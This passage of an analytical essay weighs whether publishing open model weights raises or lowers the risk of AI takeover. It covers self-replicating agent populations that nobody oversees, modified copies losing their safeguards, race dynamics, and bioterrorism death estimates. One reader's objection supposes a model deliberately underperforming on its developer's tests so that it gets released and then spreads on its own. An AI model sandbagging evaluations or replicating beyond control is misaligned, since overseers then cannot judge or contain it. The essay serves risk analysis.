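The second part must leave out takeovers that would have happened anyway. If the two dangers are independent, an analyst who has estimated the chance that a rogue population could take over has to multiply it by 1 − *P* to get the chance of an additional takeover. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. With *P* at 50%, the correction removes half of the estimate, and with *P* at 10%, it removes only a tenth.

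### Safeguards that might survive modification

A safeguard lowers *a* only if it still works on copies that other people have changed. Refusal training usually doesn't, and separate monitoring programs run only if the user chooses to run them. Some researchers hope that changes made during pretraining, the first stage of training, will last better.

One approach is alignment pretraining, which adds many documents about AI systems behaving well to the data a model first learns from. According to the summary in *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, these documents reduced the model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while documents about misaligned AI increased it. Researchers got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining, so a developer might not have to retrain a model from scratch.

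The gap between 45% and 9% overstates the benefit users would get, because it shrank after post-training, though it didn't disappear. Deliberately training the model to misbehave would also be a harder test of the effect than post-training. The experiments used fairly small models, and the result may not hold for models that can work as agents for days. Alignment pretraining is worth trying because it could cheaply reduce accidental misalignment, but there is little reason to expect it to stop someone who wants a harmful agent.

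The other approach is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which has worked fairly well for biological knowledge. *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that filtered models could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering is also less suited to preventing replication, because an agent that rents a server, installs software and moves large files is using the ordinary skills of a system administrator. Removing those skills would ruin the model for many of its legitimate uses.

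How much alignment pretraining reduces *a* depends on how much of the danger is accidental. Suppose the 10% chance of an uncontained population in the high case comes 7% from people who set the model loose on purpose, 2% from accidents (misalignment in the original model or after careless fine-tuning), and 1% from abilities that people draw out later. If alignment pretraining halved the risk from accidents, the total would fall from 10% to 9%, and *a* would fall from 0.1% to 0.09%. If accidents accounted for 8 of the 10 percentage points, the same halving would reduce *a* to 0.06%.

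Defences outside the model also apply to deliberate attacks. People can patch devices, cloud companies can check large customers, and investigators can look for machines running models without their owners' knowledge. Anthropic's researchers told Cybernews that people should harden their systems against replicating agents and prepare for such agents to be permanent. If these measures halved both the chance of an uncontained population and the chance that it caused a takeover, *a* would fall from 0.1% to 0.025%. A developer should count on that reduction only if the defences will be working when it publishes the weights.

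## Estimating the effect on the pace of AI development and on public awareness

A release can change the risk of takeover even if nobody does safety research on the model and no copy escapes control. It can speed up or slow down the development of more dangerous systems, and it can make people take the danger more or less seriously. The combined effect on the risk is *s*, which is negative if the risk falls overall.

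Pace matters because alignment research and regulation take time. If dangerous systems arrive a year later, researchers have another year to learn how to control them. The extra year is less valuable if researchers can learn little until they have nearly dangerous systems to study.

### Outsiders who make models more capable

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders study misalignment, but it also lets them improve models' general capabilities. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, expects open-weight models to reduce the risk of takeover on balance, but he counts this capabilities work as a probable harm. He doesn't estimate how large that harm is.

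Some of the research in the CSET sample involved compressing models, and better compression methods help every company that runs models, including those closest to building dangerous systems. But the leading companies have far more computing power than the outsiders, so this effect is probably small for today's models.

The effect of releasing weights on the pace of AI development could become large. Greenblatt would probably oppose releasing the weights of a model that could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, a year's algorithmic progress would take eight months. Releasing the weights would offer this speedup to every developer with enough computing power to use the model, rather than only to the company that built it.

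### Advances that a release reveals

Published weights come with a configuration file that describes the model's structure, because software needs it to run the model. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models retrieve information from long texts, worked out the model's design from this file. Of its 93 layers, 69 look back at earlier text using a fixed amount of memory, however long the text is. The other 24 keep an index of the whole text, which takes more memory.

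Competitors can copy such a design, but this one was already public in Kimi-Linear-48B, a much smaller model that used the same pattern. They did learn that it works in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which is useful to know before paying for a training run of that size.

Greenblatt thinks it is bad to publish a model that reveals a major advance the other leading developers don't know about. He doesn't consider this decisive in most cases, because most AI companies leak their methods anyway.

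Competitors can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. This can be done with closed models too. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, recounts Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

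A company that hosts a model can hide the model's reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, but it can't do so once people have the weights. Releasing the weights also lets competitors avoid a limit of imitation. Suppose a model trained to imitate a stronger one has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the stronger one wouldn't have done. In a task of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such departure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the imitator has had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A competitor with the weights can instead start from the model itself and train it further.

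### Kimi K3 and the money behind AI development

If customers move to cheap open models, the leading companies earn less and may invest less in the next generation, and the slower pace could make takeover less likely. Greenblatt mentions this in a footnote as a more speculative possibility.

Kimi K3 looks like a good test. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and began selling access. It published the weights on 27 July, according to Chang (2026), *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, notes that the model came third on a general index of ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

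Investors reacted at once to the launch of Kimi K3. International Business Times Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* gives one analyst's estimate that it cut the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. Contracts that track the two companies on cryptocurrency exchanges fell less between 15 and 17 July, by 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic. Taboga found the largest falls among Moonshot's Chinese rivals. MiniMax lost 17.1%, and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, lost 35.1%.

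These falls are weak evidence about the effect of publishing weights. They happened ten days before anyone could download Kimi K3, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor, and perhaps to Moonshot's promise to publish. Taboga also warns that during the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran.

Kimi K3 was also not especially cheap. Its price per token was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running all the index tests cost only 29% less. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights did help with this shortage, since other companies could then host the model.

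DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, is a better test of the effect on investment, because more time has passed. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for a comparable OpenAI model. Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, weekly use of the four leading American companies' closed models rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Their share of all use on OpenRouter fell from 64% to 23%, but total use grew about a hundredfold.

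Investment might have grown even faster without R1. But if cheap open models do slow the leading companies, the effect has so far been too small to see, so it should get little weight in *s*.

### Whether a strong release makes others race

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out and took the top place on the index. Google released new models too. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though Taboga knows of no public evidence for this. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so Kimi K3 can at most have brought these releases forward. That could still speed up development if each early release pushes the next competitor to hurry.

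The American government's response was mixed. According to Malay Mail's *Chinese AI surge puts pressure on Trump, challenges US giants* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, condemned large-scale distillation and suggested that Moonshot had evaded export controls on Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department was investigating Chinese companies' use of those chips, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an Axios report that Kimi K3 had revived attempts to keep foreign open models out of the United States. Officials worried about innovation had blocked similar draft rules the year before.

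Tighter chip controls would probably slow Chinese developers, but a ban on Chinese models would protect the revenue of American companies, which are further ahead, and so might speed up frontier development. Opponents of regulation used the episode to argue for leaving American developers alone. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the country would keep winning as long as it didn't sabotage itself with unnecessary rules.

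Companies had released models quickly, while the government was still discussing restrictions. On balance, the reaction to Kimi K3 suggests slightly faster development, but most of that reaction came before the weights were public and would probably have happened even if the model had only been offered as a hosted service.

### The lead-time argument

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to pause development to make its systems safer. If the rival keeps going, the lead is gone after six months, and a longer pause lets the rival build a dangerous system first, possibly with less care. A company acting alone can therefore pause for no longer than its lead unless it is willing to be overtaken. If an open-weight developer were only four months behind, that limit would fall to four months.

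The limit applies to companies that act alone. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes two ways around it in a published plan for an imaginary developer called Magma. Frontier developers might agree to pause together, for example for more than four months, or Magma might let others overtake it.

On 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies released a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating worldwide. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei regards the American lead over China as a limit on how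 far democratic countries can slow down alone. President Trump opposed any slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The reaction in China shows how hard the last step would be. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal "a response to Chinese competition". But it also reports that Chinese standards officials, too, want AI development monitored because it may go beyond human control.

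A close follower might be less of an obstacle than the simple argument assumes. *America First*, an essay written soon after Kimi K3's release, points out that people who fear being overtaken by China often also say that Chinese models depend on copying American ones. If the second claim is true, an American slowdown would slow China as well. For example, if half of a follower's progress came from learning from new American models, and that half stopped when the models stopped appearing, the follower would need 12 months instead of six to close a six-month gap. If the share were 90%, it would need five years.

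Nobody has measured this share, and the essay calls the idea speculative. Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use, so the share is well below 100%. Anthropic's position is in between, since Amodei thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but can't make it equal.

The argument is more about how closely competitors follow the leading developers than about whether they publish weights. Moonshot would have been just as near the frontier if it had kept Kimi K3 private. Publishing the weights let other developers start from the same level, which increases the number of companies a joint pause would have to include, although few of them have the computing power to build the next model.

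Publishing a model's weights matters much more when the leading developer does it. If a company with a six-month lead publishes the weights of a model it finished two months ago, its rivals immediately have a system that they would have needed four more months to match. The company's lead shrinks to whatever progress it has made in those two months. It would also be giving its rivals the capabilities that Amodei wants to stop them from extracting by distillation.

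### Public awareness

Greenblatt thinks open-weight models also reduce the risk by showing society what AI can do. People who have used a capable system may support regulation earlier than people who have only read about one, and companies may find it harder to hide dangers that anyone can demonstrate.

There is little evidence that this has led to regulation of dangerous AI. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems about two weeks after R1's release, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July 2025. But the debate over such restrictions has been about privacy, security, censorship and dependence on China. After Kimi K3, American officials talked about stolen technology and smuggled chips. Keeping a foreign company's products out of government offices doesn't stop a domestic company from building a system it can't control.

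The events that made people worry about controlling AI came mostly from closed models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the new prominence of AI safety to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and to a series of hacks by AI systems, especially the attack on Hugging Face.

Some warnings depend on access to a model's weights, such as Palisade's demonstration of a model copying itself. Neither this demonstration nor Anthropic's later one has visibly led to a law, but both are recent. Willison suggests that Kimi K3's ability to design a chip for a small AI model helps explain why people now take automated AI research more seriously. Moonshot could have shown this ability without publishing the model.

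Awareness can also make the danger worse. A government that learns what AI can do may decide to regulate it, or may decide that it must not come second. Even if awareness produces rules, widespread open models make them harder to enforce. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. Rules that rely on developers controlling their models don't work well for these.

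### A value for *s*

Measuring pace in days makes these effects easier to compare. Suppose *P* is 10%, and another 100 days of preparation would reduce it to 9%. Each of those days then reduces *P* by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The following values are guesses for one release near the frontier by a developer that would otherwise offer the model as a hosted service. Awareness doesn't change the date directly, so its value is the number of days of preparation that would reduce the risk by the same amount.

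| Effect of the release | Equivalent days of preparation lost | Percentage points added to *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders improve general capabilities | 0.5 | +0.005 |
| Competitors learn from the model | 0.5 | +0.005 |
| Leading companies earn and invest less | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Rivals and governments race, and leads shrink | 1.5 | +0.015 |
| Public awareness grows | −1 | −0.010 |
| **Total, *s*** | **1** | **+0.010** |

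The illustrative value is therefore *s* = +0.01 percentage points. It is positive because the evidence of faster releases is slightly better than the evidence that open models have cut investment or brought useful regulation. This is a weak reason, and the sign could easily be wrong. If awareness were worth three days instead of one, *s* would be −0.01. If the race took away four days instead of 1.5, *s* would be +0.035.

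The numbers in the last column also depend on how much each extra day reduces *P*. Someone who thinks that 100 more days would reduce *P* by only 0.1 points should divide them all by ten. For a model well behind the best ones already public, *s* is close to zero, since competitors have little to learn from it and governments have no reason to react.

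## Finding the break-even point with worked numbers

Besides values for *r*, *a* and *s*, the calculation needs a probability of takeover and a number of deaths from misuse. Ryan Greenblatt estimated both in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), and argued that a release can be worth making even if it kills many people.

### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt was writing shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies had such models already or soon would, and asked whether it would be bad to publish the weights of one.

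He compares a world where developers publish models with this ability to one where nobody does and the closed models have good safeguards. He estimates that the first world would have about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would as hosted services. He doubts they would, so, counting only benefits and misuse, he considers the release harmful.

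He then counts misalignment, putting the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. He expects open weights to reduce this danger through outside research and public awareness. Because the danger is so large, he thinks even a modest reduction probably outweighs the deaths from misuse. He doesn't fully defend this step, since it depends on how much the extra research and awareness are worth.

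If companies and governments were going to handle the later risks competently, there would be less risk for research to remove, and the benefits of release wouldn't justify the deaths from misuse. Those benefits would also be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he thinks people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against them either, because the releases probably help and a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging. He does want the public to hold companies to their own safety policies. A company that published such a model after promising not to would deserve criticism for breaking its promise.

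He thinks open weights will probably become bad once models can replicate and adapt autonomously, or can speed up algorithmic progress in AI by a factor of about 1.5. He is less sure about models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons, but expects releasing their weights to be harmful too. He might accept even very capable open models if misalignment seemed basically solved. He doesn't seem to have published a revised estimate since.

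### Checking the deaths from misuse

Greenblatt's figures don't quite multiply to 100,000 expected deaths a year. He takes COVID-19's toll as about 30 million and says that open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Thirty million times 0.1% is 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, which would lower the product to about 22,000. Greenblatt does say that a few pandemics are far deadlier than the rest and that one attack could inspire others. These could account for a factor of three or more, but he doesn't show the calculation.

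The most detailed independent estimate is lower. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how many individuals or very small groups have the training to make a virus, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. He supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The reviewers, six experts and five successful forecasters, gave a smaller median increase, from 2,000 to 8,000. If AI or other tools also helped to find new viruses, Righetti's estimate would be 50,000 expected deaths a year.

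Righetti's 14,000 is the median of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. An expected-value calculation needs the average, which is higher because it includes a few very high possibilities. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about 58,000 with AI's help and 8,000 without it. The difference of 50,000 is half of Greenblatt's figure, although Righetti leaves out governments and larger groups.

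Other forecasters think AI could raise the chance of an epidemic by more than Greenblatt estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. But an epidemic that passes the 100,000 mark could still kill far fewer people than COVID-19 did. The extra 1.2 percentage points mean 30,000 expected deaths a year if the average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's central figure, and 360,000 if it kills 30 million.

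The same experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. They lowered this estimate to 0.4% if the strongest models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Releasing weights accounts for only part of this gap, because governments could require DNA screening either way.

A laboratory trial gives some reason to lower these estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe an eight-week experiment with 153 novices. Among those with only internet access, 6.6% completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had mid-2025 AI models. Forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. After they saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell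 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said this estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

| Estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic, before and after | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | 100,000 |
| Righetti | 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% to 1.5% | no estimate |
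| Parry and colleagues, if a trial found fivefold help | 0.3% to 0.7% | no estimate |

Greenblatt's estimate has the lowest probability here and the highest death toll, because he assumes much deadlier pandemics. All the estimates could be too low if governments are the bigger danger. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post that generally favours openness, treats terrorists as a smaller worry than a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions. A one-in-10,000 chance of that each year, with a billion deaths, would add 100,000 expected deaths a year and double Greenblatt's figure. His 100,000 is a reasonable starting value, though it covers a whole class of releases over a year rather than one model.

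### Objections from Greenblatt's readers

Readers of Greenblatt's post criticised nearly every part of the argument. One said it overestimated the research benefit of large models, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. This reader argued that small models will take longer than large ones to become able to help bioterrorists, so developers could publish only small models for now and keep most of the research benefit. Others answered that researchers do use 70-billion-parameter models and will use larger ones as the tools improve.

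Much of the research on emergent misalignment used small models, which supports the sceptic, but the effect was most reliable in the largest models, which suggests that some work needs the large release. If the sceptic is right and only 2% of weight-dependent work needs the large release, instead of the 10% in the middle estimate, *r* falls from 0.15% to 0.03%.

Another reader worried mainly that a dangerous model would deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, so the developer would think it safe and publish it, and copies would then spread on their own. This would raise *a* and make tests before release less useful as a protection. A third reader pointed out that a country unable to train a frontier model might still be able to fine-tune one at large scale. That belongs partly in *M* and partly in *s*, since it increases the number of actors near the frontier.

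One reader objected that the estimate of deaths might be too high because terrorists rarely choose the methods that would do the most damage for the least effort. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists. But he thought it was hard to be confident that no one would make a slightly competent attempt, and a handful of such attempts would be enough to produce a probability as low as his.

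### Whether open models have reached his limits

No public test seems to measure an open-weight model against either of Greenblatt's main limits. The closest evidence is on replication, where Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2 managed parts of the process in simplified tests. That doesn't clearly cross the limit, which also requires adapting to obstacles on real networks, but a developer would be unwise to assume that the next open model won't cross it.

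The limit on AI research is harder to judge. Greenblatt thinks AI R&D-4, the level at which Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protection against automated AI research, probably corresponds to slightly more than a 1.5-fold speedup. An outsider would have to compare how fast a research team works with and without the model, which general benchmarks don't measure. Kimi K3's ability to design a chip suggests that open models can do useful technical work, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research. Because open models lag closed ones only slightly, a developer should expect an open model to reach this limit within months of the first closed one.

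It is unclear whether open models have even reached the lower level that Greenblatt's argument is about. Late-2026 open models are more than a year newer than o3, which matched leading virologists on the troubleshooting test, so some have probably caught up with o3. But models of o3's generation didn't help novices in the laboratory trial, and Greenblatt gave o3 only about a 35% chance of meeting the standard.

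### A worked example

The calculation below puts Greenblatt's figures into the formula from "Setting up the calculation with misalignment included" and uses illustrative values for the other inputs. Greenblatt didn't do this calculation himself.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | 30% | Greenblatt |
| *L* | 5.5 billion deaths | 20% of 8.2 billion people, divided by 30% |
| *M* | 100,000 deaths | Greenblatt, for one year |
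| *B* | 0 | the least favourable assumption for release |
| *r* | 0.15% of *P* | "Estimating how much alignment research a release makes possible" |
| *a* | 0.001 or 0.1 percentage points | "Estimating the danger from agents that nobody oversees" |
| *s* | 0.01 percentage points | "Estimating the effect on the pace of AI development and on public awareness" |

*L* is a little too high, because Greenblatt's 20% includes deaths from causes other than takeover. If those made up a quarter of the total, *L* would be 4.1 billion. All the results below would be smaller, but none would change sign.

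To make up for misuse, the release has to lower the probability of takeover by 100,000 / 5,470,000,000, or about 0.0018 percentage points, which would take *P* from 30% to 29.9982%. This change is so small that Greenblatt's conclusion looks plausible even without a careful estimate of the benefits.

Research removes 0.15% of 30%, which is 0.045 points, about 25 times the amount needed. In the low case, with *a* at 0.001 points, the net reduction is

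0.045 − 0.001 − 0.010 = 0.034 points.

Multiplied by *L*, that saves about 1.86 million lives. Subtracting the 100,000 deaths from misuse leaves about 1.8 million lives saved. In the high case, with *a* at 0.1 points, the sum is

0.045 − 0.100 − 0.010 = −0.065 points.

The release now causes about 3.6 million deaths by making takeover more likely, and misuse brings the total to about 3.7 million.

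The release breaks even when *a* is about 0.033 percentage points. An earlier estimate put the average chance that an uncontained population of agents would cause an additional takeover at 0.65%. At that rate, the release breaks even if it has about a 5% chance of leading to such a population. That is near the middle of the illustrative range of 1% to 10%, and nobody can currently rule out values on either side of it.

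The research benefit probably grows gradually as models improve. The danger from unsupervised agents may stay close to zero while copies die out faster than they spread, then rise sharply once each copy produces more than one successor on average. A developer that publishes successively stronger models could therefore go from a clear gain to a clear loss within one or two releases, which is why Greenblatt's limit on replication is in a sensible place.

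If researchers had good structured access, *r* would be 0.03%, as estimated in "Checking whether researchers could get the same access another way". Research would then remove only 0.009 points, less than the 0.01 points that *s* adds, and the release would lead to about 210,000 more deaths even in the low case. The same would happen if the sceptical reader is right that researchers hardly need large open models.

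The estimate of *s* as 0.01 points needs a correction because it assumed that *P* was 10% and that 100 days of extra preparation would reduce *P* by a tenth. If 100 days also removed a tenth of a 30% risk, *s* would be 0.03 points. The low case would still save about 670,000 lives, down from 1.8 million, and the release would break even at *a* = 0.013 points instead of 0.033.

With that correction, each day of lost preparation adds 0.03 points. If publishing a model that sped up AI research brought dangerous systems forward by just two days, *s* would be 0.06 points, and the release would lose nearly a million lives even in the low case for *a*. Greenblatt's limit on AI research therefore doesn't depend on the value being exactly 1.5. A smaller speedup could make the release harmful if many developers used the model.

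The number of deaths from misuse is the best-supported term in this example, but it affects the result least because Greenblatt's estimate of *P* makes takeover so much more important. Using Righetti's 12,000 deaths instead of 100,000 barely changes either case, and even a million would leave the original low case positive.

### How the result depends on the risk of takeover

The less likely takeover is, the fewer lives alignment research can be expected to save. If *a* and *s* are both zero, the research offsets 100,000 deaths from misuse only when *P* is above about 1.2%. With *r* at 0.03%, *P* has to be above about 6%. With the lowest estimate of *r*, 0.0009%, the research can't offset those deaths at any value of *P*, because it would save only about 49,000 lives even if takeover were otherwise certain.

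Including *s* makes it even harder for the release to break even. The table shows the largest *a* at which the release still breaks even, first with *s* fixed at 0.01 points and then with *s* proportional to *P*. All figures except *P* are in percentage points.

| *P* | Research gain, *rP* | Break-even *a*, *s* fixed | Break-even *a*, *s* proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015 | none | none |
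| 5% | 0.0075 | none | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.023 |

"None" means that the release causes a net loss of life even if unsupervised agents add no danger. At *P* = 10%, the low case saves only about 120,000 lives, and a modest increase in any of the harms would eliminate that gain. The result then depends on whether misuse would kill 12,000 people or 250,000, so the bioterrorism estimates matter again.

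So pessimists about AI have more reason than optimists to favour release, but only if *a* stays the same as *P* rises. Someone who thinks takeover is likely because AI systems are hard to control may also expect unsupervised agents to be more dangerous, which would increase both sides of the comparison.

### How confidence about the sign changes the result

Suppose a developer thinks either the low or the high case is true but doesn't know which. Release saves 1.76 million lives in one and costs 3.65 million in the other. If the developer is 70% confident in the low case, the expected result is

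0.70 × 1,760,000 − 0.30 × 3,650,000 ≈ 135,000 lives saved.

At 65% confidence, the same sum gives about 135,000 lives lost, compared with about 135,000 saved at 70%. The result therefore depends on a five-point difference in confidence about something nobody has measured. The break-even confidence is about 67.5%, so a developer who considers both cases equally likely (50% confidence) should not release the weights.

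If the two cases are equally likely, the expected value of *a* is the ordinary average of the two estimates, 0.0505 points, and the release leads to an expected net loss of about 950,000 lives. Because the estimates differ by a factor of 100, people often take the middle value on a logarithmic scale instead. That value is 0.01 points, which makes the release appear to save about 1.3 million lives. The logarithmic average is a sensible way to find a typical value, but it understates the expected harm, most of which comes from the bad case.

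### Waiting before a decision that nobody can reverse

The expected values above compare releasing now with never releasing. A developer can also wait, which has its own value because nobody can undo a release.

Take the developer with 70% confidence, who expects to save 135,000 lives by releasing now. Suppose three months of testing would show which case is true, and the delay would cost a quarter of the benefit. The developer would then release only in the low case, with an expected saving of

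0.70 × 0.75 × 1,760,000 ≈ 920,000 lives.

Waiting is worth almost seven times as much as releasing at once. If the tests were wrong one time in five, waiting would still save about 520,000 lives after counting the full harm from dangerous models they wrongly cleared. Even with perfect tests, releasing now is better only if the developer is more than about 89% confident in the low case. If that confidence is between 67.5% and 89%, releasing now passes the ordinary expected-value test but is still worse than waiting.

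The calculation makes favorable assumptions about testing. A test can help show whether a model can copy itself onto ordinary computers, but not whether a population of copies could take over, and a model might hide its abilities. Waiting also loses much of its value if nobody uses the time to learn anything. A developer that delays a release should be able to name the result that would make it cancel.

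Releasing a model's weights also limits what others can do later. One contributor to *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* expects misuse of current models to be a minor problem, but argues that releasing sufficiently advanced weights would make most measures against takeover impossible to apply consistently. If *a* counts only the dangers that exist on the day of release, it leaves out this loss.

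Alexander would also wait, in his case before campaigning for restrictions. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he argues that societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, so a small attack would probably come before a large one and lead governments to ban open weights. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the small attack might never happen.

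This may be a good argument for an activist with limited political influence. It is less reassuring to a developer, because a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave the published models available. If the model behind that attack were already capable of much worse, the attack would have come too late to serve as a warning.

Özcan and colleagues propose tying the degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under such a rule, a developer that didn't know whether release would save lives on net would have to withhold the weights, though it could still offer other kinds of access. In the low case, withholding them would give up 1.8 million expected lives. Greenblatt's argument is useful partly because it makes this loss visible. But releasing the weights in the high case would lose twice as many expected lives.

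### One company deciding for everyone

Greenblatt says that publishing a model with a reasonable chance of helping amateurs make bioweapons would be a "unilateral and aggressive action". He would make an exception if an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly. His objection is partly about who decides, so it applies even if the company has the numbers right.

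There is also a statistical reason to distrust a company acting alone. Suppose a release would be harmful, and five companies with similar models each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial. The probability that at least one of them releases its weights is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The most optimistic company makes the decision for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

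A company can correct for this by treating the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that release is beneficial, and companies judge correctly 80% of the time. After concluding that release is beneficial, it should be 80% confident. If it then learns that three others independently reached the opposite conclusion, the odds that release is beneficial become 0.8 × 0.2³ to 0.2 × 0.8³, or 1 to 16, and its confidence should fall to about 6%.

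In practice the correction should be much smaller. Companies read the same research and so make the same mistakes, and a company that sells access to closed models has other reasons to keep its weights. Their restraint is most informative about safety when they explain it and publish their estimates. In related remarks to Canadian members of parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he wants a framework for knowing who can train the most powerful models and what people may do with them. He favours publishing every model that doesn't carry the gravest risks.

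### People who didn't consent

Either choice could kill people who wouldn't have agreed to it, since releasing the weights could enable a pandemic and withholding them could block outside research that would have prevented a takeover. Many people still think causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, particularly when the deaths are fairly predictable and the benefit is speculative.

A developer can include this view by giving extra weight to the deaths the release would cause. In the low case, if only deaths from misuse get the extra weight, the release remains worthwhile until each one counts for more than 18 lives saved. But the low case also includes about 55,000 expected deaths through unsupervised agents and 550,000 through the effect on pace. If all three kinds of death get the extra weight, the release stops being worthwhile once each death counts for about 3.5 lives saved.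 At *P* = 10%, the threshold is only about 1.2 lives.

People who reject any trade of this kind, whatever the ratio, won't accept the formula's result. They care whether the release would expose people to a serious danger without their agreement. Some form of public decision would answer part of their objection, but a company's calculation can't replace that decision.

### Counting future generations

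An AI takeover could end human influence over the future even if many people survived it. Greenblatt's figures of a 30% chance of takeover and expected deaths of 20% imply that about two thirds of people would die in a takeover. Someone who cares about all the people who might otherwise live later would use a much larger *L*.

Counting future generations barely moves the break-even point. With *L* a thousand times larger, the break-even value of *a* rises only from 0.033 to 0.035 points, because the 100,000 deaths from misuse already had little weight. The result becomes much larger, though. The low case would save almost two billion lives instead of about two million, and the high case would lose more than three billion. The sign of the misalignment term then becomes nearly the only thing that matters, and nobody is sure whether it is positive or negative.

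Giving weight to future people also makes waiting more attractive. A delay of a few months does them almost no harm unless it changes whether a takeover happens, whereas a release that makes takeover more likely could deprive them of everything. A developer that appeals to the distant future to justify accepting deaths now should therefore be especially reluctant to hurry.

### Counting only the months before an equal model appears

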